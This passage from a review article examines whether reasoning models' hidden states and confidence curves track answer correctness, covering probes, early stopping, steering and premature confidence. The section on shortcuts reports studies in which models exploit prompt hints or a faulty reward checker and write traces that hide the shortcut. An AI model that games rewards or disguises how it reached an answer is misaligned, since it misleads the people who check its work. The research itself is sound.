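Here $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, $p_i$ is the probe's output, $w$ is the ratio of wrong to right answers in the training data, and $\alpha$ is a tunable setting. With $\alpha = 1$, right and wrong answers have equal total weight, and the probe's probabilities are too low wherever right answers are common. In this example $w$ is 0.30, so the probe would give an answer with an 80% chance of being right a probability of about 55%. The search yielded $\alpha = 2$ for this model and dataset, which partly corrects this.

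### How well it predicts

The experiments covered QwQ-32B and five R1-Distill models ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained separate probes on GSM8K, MATH, AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. They tested each probe on new problems from the same source, which for AIME were the 2025 problems.

They report AUROCs above 0.7 throughout, and above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, but one of their tables gives 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on KnowLogic. On mathematics, the probes for that model reached 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME.

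The best result comes from the smallest test. The researchers discarded runs longer than 30,000 tokens, which left R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with 25 AIME problems and 104 chunks. Chunks from one problem often repeat the same answer, so the test has far fewer than 104 independent cases.

The next table gives the calibration results. Its last column estimates the Brier score on AIME of a constant forecast equal to the share of test answers that were right. That share can be calculated, up to rounding, from the accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report.

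| Model | ECE: GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic | Brier on AIME: probe | constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
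| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The paper describes these ECEs as below 0.1. That is true on GSM8K and nearly true on MATH, but on AIME only two of the six probes have an ECE below 0.1. The AIME probe clearly beats the constant for four of the models. It does about as well as the constant for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the low Brier scores mostly reflect how few AIME answers were right (about 12% and 15%, respectively).

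Zhang and colleagues also tested whether hidden states predict correctness before the answer appears. Using R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, they trained a probe on the state at the end of every paragraph in a chunk to predict whether the chunk's answer would be right. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway, and 5 points lower 95% of the way through. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths.

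The accuracy early in the chunk is weak evidence on its own, because labelling every answer right would be correct about 70% of the time on the test chunks. The AUROC also rose along the chunk, which is better evidence. But the upcoming answer often repeats an earlier one. In the divisibility trace, 400 is already written down when the third chunk opens, so a probe applied to the chunk's first paragraph could be classifying an answer that has already appeared. The researchers do not separate new answers from repeated ones.

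Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed the hidden states of a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. The probe read the states just before the model's final-answer line, but on 510 synthetic logic questions, 56% of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. Kirin therefore withdrew an earlier description of the test as "strictly pre-answer".

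### What else the probe could be reading

If the hidden states contained a general signal of correctness, a probe trained on one kind of problem should work on another. The table gives AUROC and then ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
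| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH work well on the other. On AIME they still rank answers fairly well, but their probabilities are off by 25 percentage points or more on average. A likely reason is that a probe learns how often answers are right in its training set, and 77% of the MATH answers were right, compared with about 12% on AIME 2025. Using such a probe on harder problems would require recalibrating it first.

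Transfer between logic and mathematics is erratic. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers much better than answers to its own kind of question (0.81 against 0.67), while the GSM8K probe was close to guessing on KnowLogic. Other models differ again. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GSM8K probe reached 0.98 on the 104 AIME chunks, but QwQ's MATH probe managed only 0.55 on GSM8K. (The tables for these other models repeat the same figures for probes tested on their own dataset, apparently a copying error, so the gains and losses printed next to the transfer results are unreliable.)

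The paper has no baseline that uses only the question, so it can't show how much of the AUROC comes from telling hard problems from easy ones. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites work in which question-only probes predicted success above chance on trivia but performed less well on mathematics.

There is also no baseline that uses only the text of the trace. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran one for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. Their hidden-state probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 at both sizes. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking sentences and the position of the final answer, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Before evaluating the probes, they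 had decided that a gap of at least 0.05 would count as use of information in the hidden states, and the probe fell short of that. Adding its score to the text features still improved the prediction. Kirin likewise found that a language model fine-tuned to read the text did about as well as a hidden-state probe on logic questions.

So a careful reader of the trace may be able to see much of what a probe detects, as Podolak and Verma suggested for stated confidence. This weakens the view that hidden states contain a judgment of correctness that the trace never shows.

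Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, and it did much worse on MATH than the probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the encoding of correctness. The two models do share a base model, but the comparison varies several other things:

- The non-reasoning model contributes one state per problem, at most about 1,000 for training, against 6,259 chunks for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.
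- Its state comes at the end of a short solution. The reasoning model's final state follows several checks, and whether those checks agreed is itself evidence about the answer.
- The models make different mistakes at different rates, and some mistakes are easier to detect than others.

To address one further difference, the researchers also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers only. One could isolate the effect of training by having both models read the same finished solutions and fitting a probe to each model.

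### Stopping when the probe is confident

The evidence for the second claim comes from using the probe as a stopping rule. Zhang and colleagues went through the chunks of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on MATH in order. They cut each trace at the first answer the probe scored above a threshold and counted that answer as final.

Complete traces gave the right answer on 88.6% of problems. A threshold of 0.9 kept that accuracy and saved 19% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24%, with an accuracy of 88.2%. The abstract reports the 24% saving as involving no loss of performance, though accuracy fell by about two problems in 500. The threshold rule also did better than stopping after a fixed number of chunks. At a threshold of 0.8, it scored 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for the fixed rule at a similar number of tokens.

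Proponents of this view argue that if a model used the information in its hidden states about whether its answer is correct, it would stop once its confidence was high enough. An observer with access to the hidden states could have stopped it much earlier with almost no loss of accuracy, so they conclude that the model leaves the information unused.

Continued rechecking doesn't quite show that a model fails to act on an internal signal of correctness. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so we would expect them to reproduce its rechecking whether or not it was needed. A model could rely on an internal signal that 400 is right to keep that answer through three more checks, and still write out all three. The experiment shows that much of the later text did not change the outcome, but it does not show what made the model keep its answer.

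The researchers cut finished traces in which Gemini, given the solution, had already found the answers, whereas a live system would have to recognise for itself when the model had reached an answer. The experiment also capped traces at 10,000 tokens. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found that 56.7% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME 2025 exceeded that limit, so the savings on hard problems are unknown. They add that MATH was public before these models were trained, so a probe might partly be detecting remembered answers.

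### Stopping without reading hidden states

Other researchers have obtained similar savings using only a model's outputs. *ConCISE* (2025) describes a stopping rule that takes effect once the model has given its first answer. The rule adds a short phrase such as "So I'm" to the trace, estimates the model's confidence from the likely continuations, and stops the model if the estimate exceeds 0.5.

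Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, force an answer each time the model writes "Wait" and take the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence $c_i$. Their method, CoDE-Stop, has two triggers. One is high confidence, with a threshold that rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first two steps. The other is meant to catch runs that are getting nowhere, and it depends on a running score:

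$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1+\log\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right)v_i$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens written by step $i$. $v_i$ is 1 if $2c_i - c_{i-1}$ is below 0.55, and otherwise 0. This expression projects the next confidence by assuming that the latest change repeats. A confidence of 0.6 after 0.8 gives 0.4 and counts as unstable, while 0.6 after 0.5 gives 0.7 and does not. The logarithm gives more weight to instability early in the trace. The run stops when $D_k$ passes a limit, which the researchers tuned on 40 other competition problems and scaled to the usual length of each benchmark's traces.

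The table averages results over AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA. Token counts include the forced answers.

| Model | Accuracy: full trace | with stopping | Tokens per run: full trace | with stopping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 76.9% | 8,344 | 5,960 | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 78.1% | 7,532 | 4,287 | 43% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 7,514 | 5,848 | 22% |
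| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2% | 71.3% | 5,729 | 4,622 | 19% |

The saving claimed in the abstract is 25–50%. Averaging the percentage savings on the four benchmarks gives a figure close to that, but this gives the easy GSM8K problems as much weight as the long AIME ones. Accuracy fell for every model, with a large drop for Qwen3-14B on AIME, from 76.0% to 68.3%. DEER, an earlier rule that stops only when confidence is high, kept that model's overall accuracy at 79.6% while using 4,684 tokens per run.

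Both this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500. CoDE-Stop saved 46% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 88.4% to 83.4%. The probe saved fewer tokens but lost almost no accuracy. Because the studies used different token limits and chose different trade-offs between accuracy and token use, these results don't show which signal is better.

Some of CoDE-Stop's benefit comes from cutting off long runs. On AIME, Qwen3-4B's correct runs averaged 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. When Hosseini and colleagues normalised the weights so that long traces no longer built up higher scores, almost all the savings disappeared. Confidence was most informative early in the trace, because later it tended to rise on incorrect runs too.

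In one of their examples, the model clearly should have stopped earlier. The problem asks about the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The model correctly found 5694, then wrote "But let me check if there" 239 times and ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Hosseini and colleagues present the run as having a high instability score, which builds up only when the confidence in forced answers is low or falling. So the model's output probabilities did not reliably reflect that it had found the right number.

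If output probabilities and trace length are enough to save a fifth or more of the tokens, such savings are weak evidence about hidden states in particular. They show that reasoning models write more than they need to, and several signals can detect the excess.

### Whether a readable signal is one the model uses

A probe can recover information that has no effect on what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example from outside mathematics. When a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on its final layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time.

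To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The last layer is a poor place to do this because the model has already finished its computation for that token, and later tokens attend to the layers below. A change at the last layer can therefore affect the rest of the trace only through the choice of the next token. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar objection to the last-layer probes of Zhang and colleagues.

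Their own experiments used a model with only 3 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on a version of Countdown. The player gets six numbers and combines some of them by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes each step and can write BACK to return to an earlier position. A program can determine whether the target is still reachable from any position, so the researchers had an exact label for every step as well as the final answer. The model solved 71% of its test problems.

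From early in the trace, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then tried to improve the model's reasoning by pushing its internal activity along a chosen direction. The directions they tried were the probe's weights, the difference between average activity on correct and incorrect runs, and a vector optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely.

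None of these gave a consistent improvement. In the tests on attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 problems. The difference-of-averages direction corrected 5 answers but made 4 correct ones wrong, and the optimised vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. Adding the probe's direction at all 22 heads corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Repeating the intervention at several points in the trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

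This shows that pushing hidden states along a direction from which correctness can be read does not necessarily produce correct reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the model does not use the signal. If the model used it to decide when to backtrack, pushing every state towards "correct" would make the model continue down dead ends, and accuracy would fall. A more direct test is whether pushing towards "incorrect" makes the model write BACK more often. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed the amount of backtracking, but the changes followed no common pattern across methods and locations.

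The training data may be part of the reason. In one example trace with a target of 202, the search reaches 8 × 25 = 200, backtracks when it is one move from the solution, tries two other products, then returns to 200 and adds 2. A model trained on such traces learns to backtrack from good positions as well as bad ones, so training does less to link backtracking to whether the target can still be reached. A model trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers might behave differently.

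Kirin had no more success with a larger model. Using the probe to decide when to withhold an answer raised accuracy on the remaining 70% of answers by 4.2 points. But the model's generated answers did not improve when Kirin pushed hidden states along probe-derived directions, branched from altered states, gave extra loops to questions the probe marked as hard, or trained a small adapter.

Other interventions have had clear effects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment that copied single hidden states from a written-out solution into a run where the model had to answer directly. This recovered the answer for 17% of the states in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Hidden states can therefore carry information that the model uses to reach a solution, but this is different from a signal that a particular answer is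 right.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown with DeepSeek-R1's method and traced how it checks its own results. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped the checking, and they found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model. In this setting, the model does act on internal information about correctness. However, checking is easy in Countdown because the model only has to compare its result with a target given in the prompt, which a competition problem does not provide.

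The stopping experiments deal only with answers that score high. It would be more worrying if models also submitted answers despite signs in their hidden states that those answers were wrong. Subhnil and colleagues give some reason to doubt that this is common. Their probe gave a score of 0.5 or more to most of the wrong traces from Qwen3-8B, including 81% of those in which a single step put the right answer out of reach. Part of the reason is that most traces are right, which pushes a calibrated score up. The probe's score did dip at that step, but no single probe they tested located the step better than a rule based only on the length of the trace.

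## The view that confidence builds up whether or not the answer is right

The probe that Subhnil and colleagues tested gave most wrong traces a score of 0.5 or more. This is roughly what one would expect if a model tends to settle on an answer before its working supports it, then writes the rest of the trace to fit it. Confidence would then reflect how committed the model is to its answer, and would grow as easily on wrong answers as on right ones.

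Gai and colleagues provide most of the evidence that committing to an answer early is associated with bad reasoning. The further claim, that confidence grows at the same rate on right and wrong answers, comes from a study of mathematics problems with images, which is weaker evidence for the claim than it appears.

### Sorting traces by how their confidence grows

Gai and colleagues measure the share of forced answers that match the model's final answer at eleven points in the trace. They then calculate Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between this share and the position in the trace. This correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every point and about 0 if there is no trend. They classify traces with ρ below 0.4 as prematurely confident and the others as progressively confident.

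Rank correlation depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. A trace whose confidence climbs from 0.90 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 has a ρ of 1 and counts as progressive, even though its confidence was already near the maximum before the model wrote anything. A trace whose confidence jumps up and down can count as premature even if it starts low. As a check, the researchers used a second score that depends on how far confidence rises, and it put more than 87% of traces in each dataset into the same group. However, they chose the cut-offs for this score to match the original grouping as closely as possible, which partly explains the agreement.

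### Flaws in prematurely confident traces

The main comparison was between the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The questions came from four tests, none of them in mathematics: CSQA (everyday common sense), GPQA, the analytical reasoning part of the LSAT law school test, and MuSR (murder mysteries and other long puzzles).

OpenAI's o3-mini then audited each trace by breaking it into single statements and checking each one against the question and the earlier statements. It flagged misreadings, unsupported claims, contradictions, ignored evidence, and final answers that conflicted with the reasoning.

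| Dataset | Flaws per trace: premature | progressive | Traces with a flaw: premature | progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

The difference is large only on CSQA, where the premature group has 2.8 times as many flaws as the other group. The ratio is 1.3 on LSAT and 1.1 on GPQA and MuSR. On MuSR, the premature group has fewer flaws than the other group at some other cut-offs for ρ.

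Wrong answers tend to come from flawed reasoning, so Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison on correctly answered questions only. At a cut-off of 0.5, which gives the widest gap of the nine they tried, they report flaws in 12.5% of the premature traces on CSQA and 3.7% of the progressive ones. At their default cut-off of 0.4, the figures are 10.0% and 4.8%, a gap of about 5 percentage points, compared with 24 points over all answers. Most of the original difference on CSQA therefore seems to come from wrong answers. On GPQA, the gap among correct answers is 15 points at the default cut-off but under 4 at 0.5.

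The figures for MuSR are inconsistent. The paper reports that 67.2% of correctly answered traces and 81.3% of wrongly answered ones had at least one flaw, so the overall share should be at least 67.2%, but the table shows a lower share for both groups.

The most common flaw on all four datasets was a final answer that conflicted with the reasoning, which is the kind of conflict one would expect if the model had chosen its answer in advance. In one example from CSQA, the question was what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, then answered "go to jail".

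The example that the paper links to a confidence curve is much less convincing. The question was which ideas James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour the option "control model", and answered "manual". At least 92% of its forced answers had been "manual" from the start. Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but ruling out an option that James would like is consistent with the question. So the auditor may have overcounted contradictions, the category that matters most here. Replacing o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as auditor left a smaller difference on CSQA (30.0% against 20.4%), while on the other datasets DeepSeek-R1 found flaws in almost every trace.

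None of this measures calibration. A model that knows the answer to an easy question should be confident from the start, and that confidence can be justified even if its later reasoning is careless.

### Arithmetic puzzles, with the correct answer as the target

The Countdown experiments are closer to mathematics. In this version of the puzzle, the model must use every given number exactly once to reach the target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 as (467 + 524) − 55. Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on such puzzles with reinforcement learning and looked for premature confidence in the resulting models.

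These experiments measure the model's confidence in the correct answer (any valid equation) rather than in its own final answer. This greatly affects the results for wrong runs. If a run never comes near a solution, its confidence curve stays flat near zero, which gives a low ρ. The run then looks prematurely confident even if the model kept changing its answer.

At some points in training, the model had stopped showing its working and gave only an equation. The researchers told it to verbalise its thinking and compared it on 100 puzzles with a model that had kept its working. The model told to verbalise solved 59% of the puzzles, compared with 98% for the other, and the auditor found 169 flaws in its traces, compared with 2. Its text clearly did not explain its answer when it was asked to make 4 from four 1s. It wrote that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, then submitted an equation that used a 0 and came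 to 3.

The confidence figures from this comparison are weaker evidence because wrong answers alone could explain the whole difference. In the forced model, 55% of traces were prematurely confident, compared with 24% in the other model. But 41 of the forced model's 100 answers were wrong, and the change of target tends to put wrong runs in the premature group. If all 41 were in that group, 14 of the 59 correct runs would be prematurely confident, which is also 24%.

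Gai and colleagues also examined 100 traces from a model that still wrote out its working. With a cut-off of 0.5, the auditor found flaws in 37.3% of the prematurely confident traces and 11.8% (two of 17) of the progressive ones. Among traces with correct answers, the rates were 13.3% and 6.2% (one of 16). The direction fits the results on CSQA, but with so few progressive traces, a different result in just a couple of them could have changed the ratio a lot.

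### A reward for gradual growth

If premature confidence damages reasoning, discouraging it during training should help. Gai and colleagues tested this by modifying GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several runs on the same problem. In ordinary GRPO, run $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of runs. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The modified version cuts each run at six points, from 0% to 100% of the trace, and measures the confidence $c_{i,k}$ in the correct answer at each. It then adjusts the advantage:

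$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\, c_{i,k}, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

The setting $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. The weights add up to zero, so a run that has the correct answer from the start, or never finds it, gets a sum of 0 and no adjustment. If confidence in the correct answer rises steadily from 0 to 1, the sum is −0.70, which raises the advantage by 0.70$\eta$. The largest possible bonus, 0.90$\eta$, goes to a run whose confidence jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle. The method therefore denies early confidence a bonus that other correct runs receive, but it imposes a penalty when the model moves away from a correct answer.

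Wrong runs can also get a bonus if some of the later forced answers are correct. This helps most on hard problems, where every run in a group may fail. In that case, ordinary GRPO gives all the runs an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

The next table compares ordinary GRPO with the modified version. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

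| Test | Model | Measure | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | Qwen2.5-3B | pass@1 | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | pass@1 | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@64 | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@64 | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Hard problems from DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| Hard problems from DAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@512 | 59.1% | 61.3% |
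| SciQA (science questions) | Qwen3-8B | accuracy | 71.7% | 77.5% |

The full method improved accuracy on the harder Countdown puzzles by 42 points. The share of traces with a flaw also fell, from 93.5% to 45.5% overall and from 23.5% to 9.2% among correct answers. To find out how much of the accuracy gain came from partial credit to wrong runs, the researchers applied the adjustment to correct runs only. Accuracy still improved by 24 points, and they conclude that discouraging premature confidence helps by itself. But most correct runs receive a bonus under this scheme, so the experiment also gave more weight to correct runs. Giving every correct run the same fixed bonus would have been a useful control.

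The size of the effect is odd. On the harder puzzles $\eta$ was 0.01, so no adjustment could exceed 0.009, while advantages are typically around 1. A term this small can matter in groups where every advantage is zero, but the result would be more convincing if it held over several training runs with different random seeds. The baseline is also uncertain, because the appendix gives it as about 30% instead of 19.1%.

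The results on competition mathematics are much more modest. AIME 2025 and HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, have 30 problems each. The number solved rose from 11 to 13 on AIME, given 64 attempts at each problem, and from 3 to 5 on HMMT. The researchers had also used HMMT to decide which stage of training to evaluate, so it was not a fully independent test. The comparison on DAPO, a collection of mathematics problems for training models, is firmer because it has 500 test problems. The researchers kept only DAPO problems that the untrained model solved less than 40% of the time, and pass@1 on the test problems rose by about three points.

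These runs were also short for a reasoning model. Training capped each response at 2,048 tokens, whereas Qwen3-4B's correct runs on AIME averaged 12,000 tokens in Hosseini and colleagues' experiments. Gai and colleagues report no flaw counts for the competition problems, so it is unclear whether the reasoning improved there or only the answers.

They did test whether the models were more open about outside influence, by adding a misleading hint to each mathematics problem and checking whether the 7-billion-parameter model's trace acknowledged it. With the modified training, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K. Most traces still did not mention the hint.

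### Why hard problems might end in premature confidence

Gai and colleagues found that after ordinary reinforcement learning, hard problems encourage premature confidence, even though a guess made at the start will usually be wrong. They explain this by two factors. Reasoning utility is how much accuracy the model gains by working towards its answer instead of committing early. Reasoning accessibility is how likely the model is to work that way near the beginning of training.

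Accessibility matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. On an easy problem, some runs reach the right answer step by step, and training makes such runs more likely. On a hard problem, the model seldom reasons soundly, so training has little sound reasoning to reinforce. An occasional lucky guess still earns the full reward, and over many updates guessing can become the model's usual approach.

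The researchers estimated utility by training one model with $\eta$ at +1 and another with $\eta$ at −1, which rewards early commitment, and taking the difference in accuracy. They estimated accessibility as the average weighted sum from the formula above at an early stage of training. Two versions of Countdown with three numbers had similar utility, and the model trained on the more accessible one ended up less prematurely confident. Two versions with four numbers had similar accessibility, and the model trained on the one with higher utility ended up less prematurely confident.

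These comparisons support both factors, but they don't fit well with the paper's claim that accessibility dominates on hard problems. The easier and harder puzzles in the table above, both four-number versions, had similar accessibility, so the difference between them must come from utility. Gai and colleagues note, though, that utility falls again when problems become so hard that the model fails either way.

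The score is also ambiguous when confidence refers to the correct answer, because an average near zero can mean either that the model commits early or that it hardly ever finds the answer. The score was −0.018 after ordinary training on the harder puzzles and −0.298 after modified training, but some of this change must reflect the rise in accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1%. If wrong runs contribute nothing, dividing each score by the accuracy gives about −0.09 and −0.49 per correct run. Confidence therefore probably did rise more gradually in correct runs, but the raw scores exaggerate the change.

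Gai and colleagues also report that larger models are more prone to premature confidence. On chemistry questions from SciQA, the share of prematurely confident traces was higher in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 than in the 1.7-billion-parameter version, even before reinforcement learning. But larger models also know more chemistry, so some of their early confidence may be justified.

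Premature confidence seems to be much less of a problem on competition mathematics than on multiple-choice science questions. After reinforcement learning, three models trained on hard DAPO problems scored between −0.52 and −0.46, while the three models trained on SciQA all scored within 0.04 of zero. A steady rise in confidence from 0 to 1 gives a score of −0.70 and a flat curve gives 0, so confidence on the competition problems was still building up over much of the trace.

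### Early commitment to answers taken from shortcuts

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* approaches the subject by giving models a way to avoid the work. The experiments used difficult mathematics problems, as well as some programming tasks, and three small models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- an explicit hint, in which the prompt said that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which was the correct one
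- a hidden hint, in which the correct answer appeared as the problem's index number and the model learned during reinforcement learning to use it
- a biased reward, in which the checker used in training accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one

With the hints, a trace counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. With the biased reward, a trace counted as a shortcut if its answer satisfied the faulty checker but was wrong. The researchers measured confidence after each reasoning step and calculated the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when confidence is high early. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing shortcut traces from genuine ones on mathematics, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

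| Measure of confidence | Explicit hint | Hidden hint | Biased reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Agreement among eight forced answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Entropy of the next token when forced to answer | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Probability of saying the answer would pass | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |
| Stated numerical confidence | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |

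Agreement and entropy identified the shortcuts fairly well in all three settings. (For entropy with the biased reward, one of the paper's tables gives 0.904 and another gives 0.928.) Models that took a shortcut committed to an answer earlier, while confidence in genuine solutions grew more gradually. Stated confidence was erratic. With the explicit hint, most shortcut traces received higher confidence than genuine ones when the model was asked for a number, but lower confidence when it was asked whether the answer would pass.

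The early confidence was often justified, however, because the shortcut answers were correct in both hint settings and the model had read them in the prompt. The problem is that the traces present the answer as the result of a calculation.

With the biased reward, early commitment was associated with wrong answers. Agreement separated the shortcut answers, which were wrong by definition, from the genuine ones, which were right, with an AUROC of 0.941. So confidence early in the trace can be a sign that the answer is wrong if training has taught the model a habit that produces wrong answers. Because the reward was deliberately faulty, this result doesn't show how often the same thing happens when the checker works.

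### Confidence curves for right and wrong answers

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compare right and wrong answers directly. They used MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, charts and other images, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model that they prompted to reason step by step. Its traces averaged only about 170 tokens. At each point in a trace, they measured the probability the model assigned to its final answer and subtracted the probability it assigned to that answer without any reasoning.

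The probability rose at almost the same rate whether the final answer was right or wrong. According to Welch and colleagues, this happens because the model's reasoning has already reached a conclusion, true or not, by the time it writes its answer. They call this implicit answer conditioning, and they regard equal rises for right and wrong answers as its distinguishing sign. Damani and colleagues gave a similar explanation for inflated token probabilities.

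### What a rational reasoner's curves would look like

A perfectly rational reasoner would produce equal rises too. If it could predict that it would be more confident in a claim after another page of working, it should already be more confident now. Its expected later confidence must therefore equal its present confidence:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{\text{later}} \mid b_{\text{now}}] = b_{\text{now}}$$

A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale. The exact probability of success in Zhou and colleagues' work is another example.

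Suppose a rational reasoner has to choose between answers A and B. It starts with a confidence of 0.5 in each and works until its confidence in one of them reaches 0.95. Its confidence in A ends at 0.95 half the time and at 0.05 half the time, so the average is still 0.5, as the property requires. Since the reasoner is calibrated, its answer is wrong 5% of the time.

In the 50 wrong runs, the reasoner's confidence in its final answer rose from 0.5 to 0.95, just as it did in the 950 right ones. Whenever this reasoner stops at 0.95, it has a 95% chance of being right, whatever path its confidence took. The path therefore gives no further information about whether the answer is right, so the average confidence curve must be the same for wrong and right runs.

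An overconfident reasoner might also start at 0.5 and stop at 0.95, but be wrong on 300 of the 1,000 problems. Its curves could look exactly the same. Its overconfidence only shows when someone counts how many of the answers given with 95% confidence are wrong.

The curves rise because the researcher waits until the run is over to pick which answer to follow. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result that a calibrated forecast of success has the same average throughout the trace. The rational reasoner's forecast that its final answer will be right stays at 0.95, and its confidence in A averages 0.5 throughout. Only its confidence in the answer it eventually chooses rises in every run.

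This effect remains when the target is the correct answer, as it is in Gai and colleagues' training. The rational reasoner's confidence in the correct answer starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.95 in 95% of runs and 0.05 in the rest, so the final average is 0.905. The average rises because the researcher, unlike the reasoner, knows which answer is correct.

So equal rises on MathVista do not show that anything is wrong. Welch and colleagues also subtract the starting level from the curves, so right answers could have had a higher probability than wrong ones throughout. The study's other measurements are much better evidence. The next table covers Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista without reasoning, with prompted reasoning, and in the version trained to reason. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one.

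| Measure of confidence | PRR: no reasoning | prompted | trained | ECE: no reasoning | prompted | trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.233 | 0.194 |
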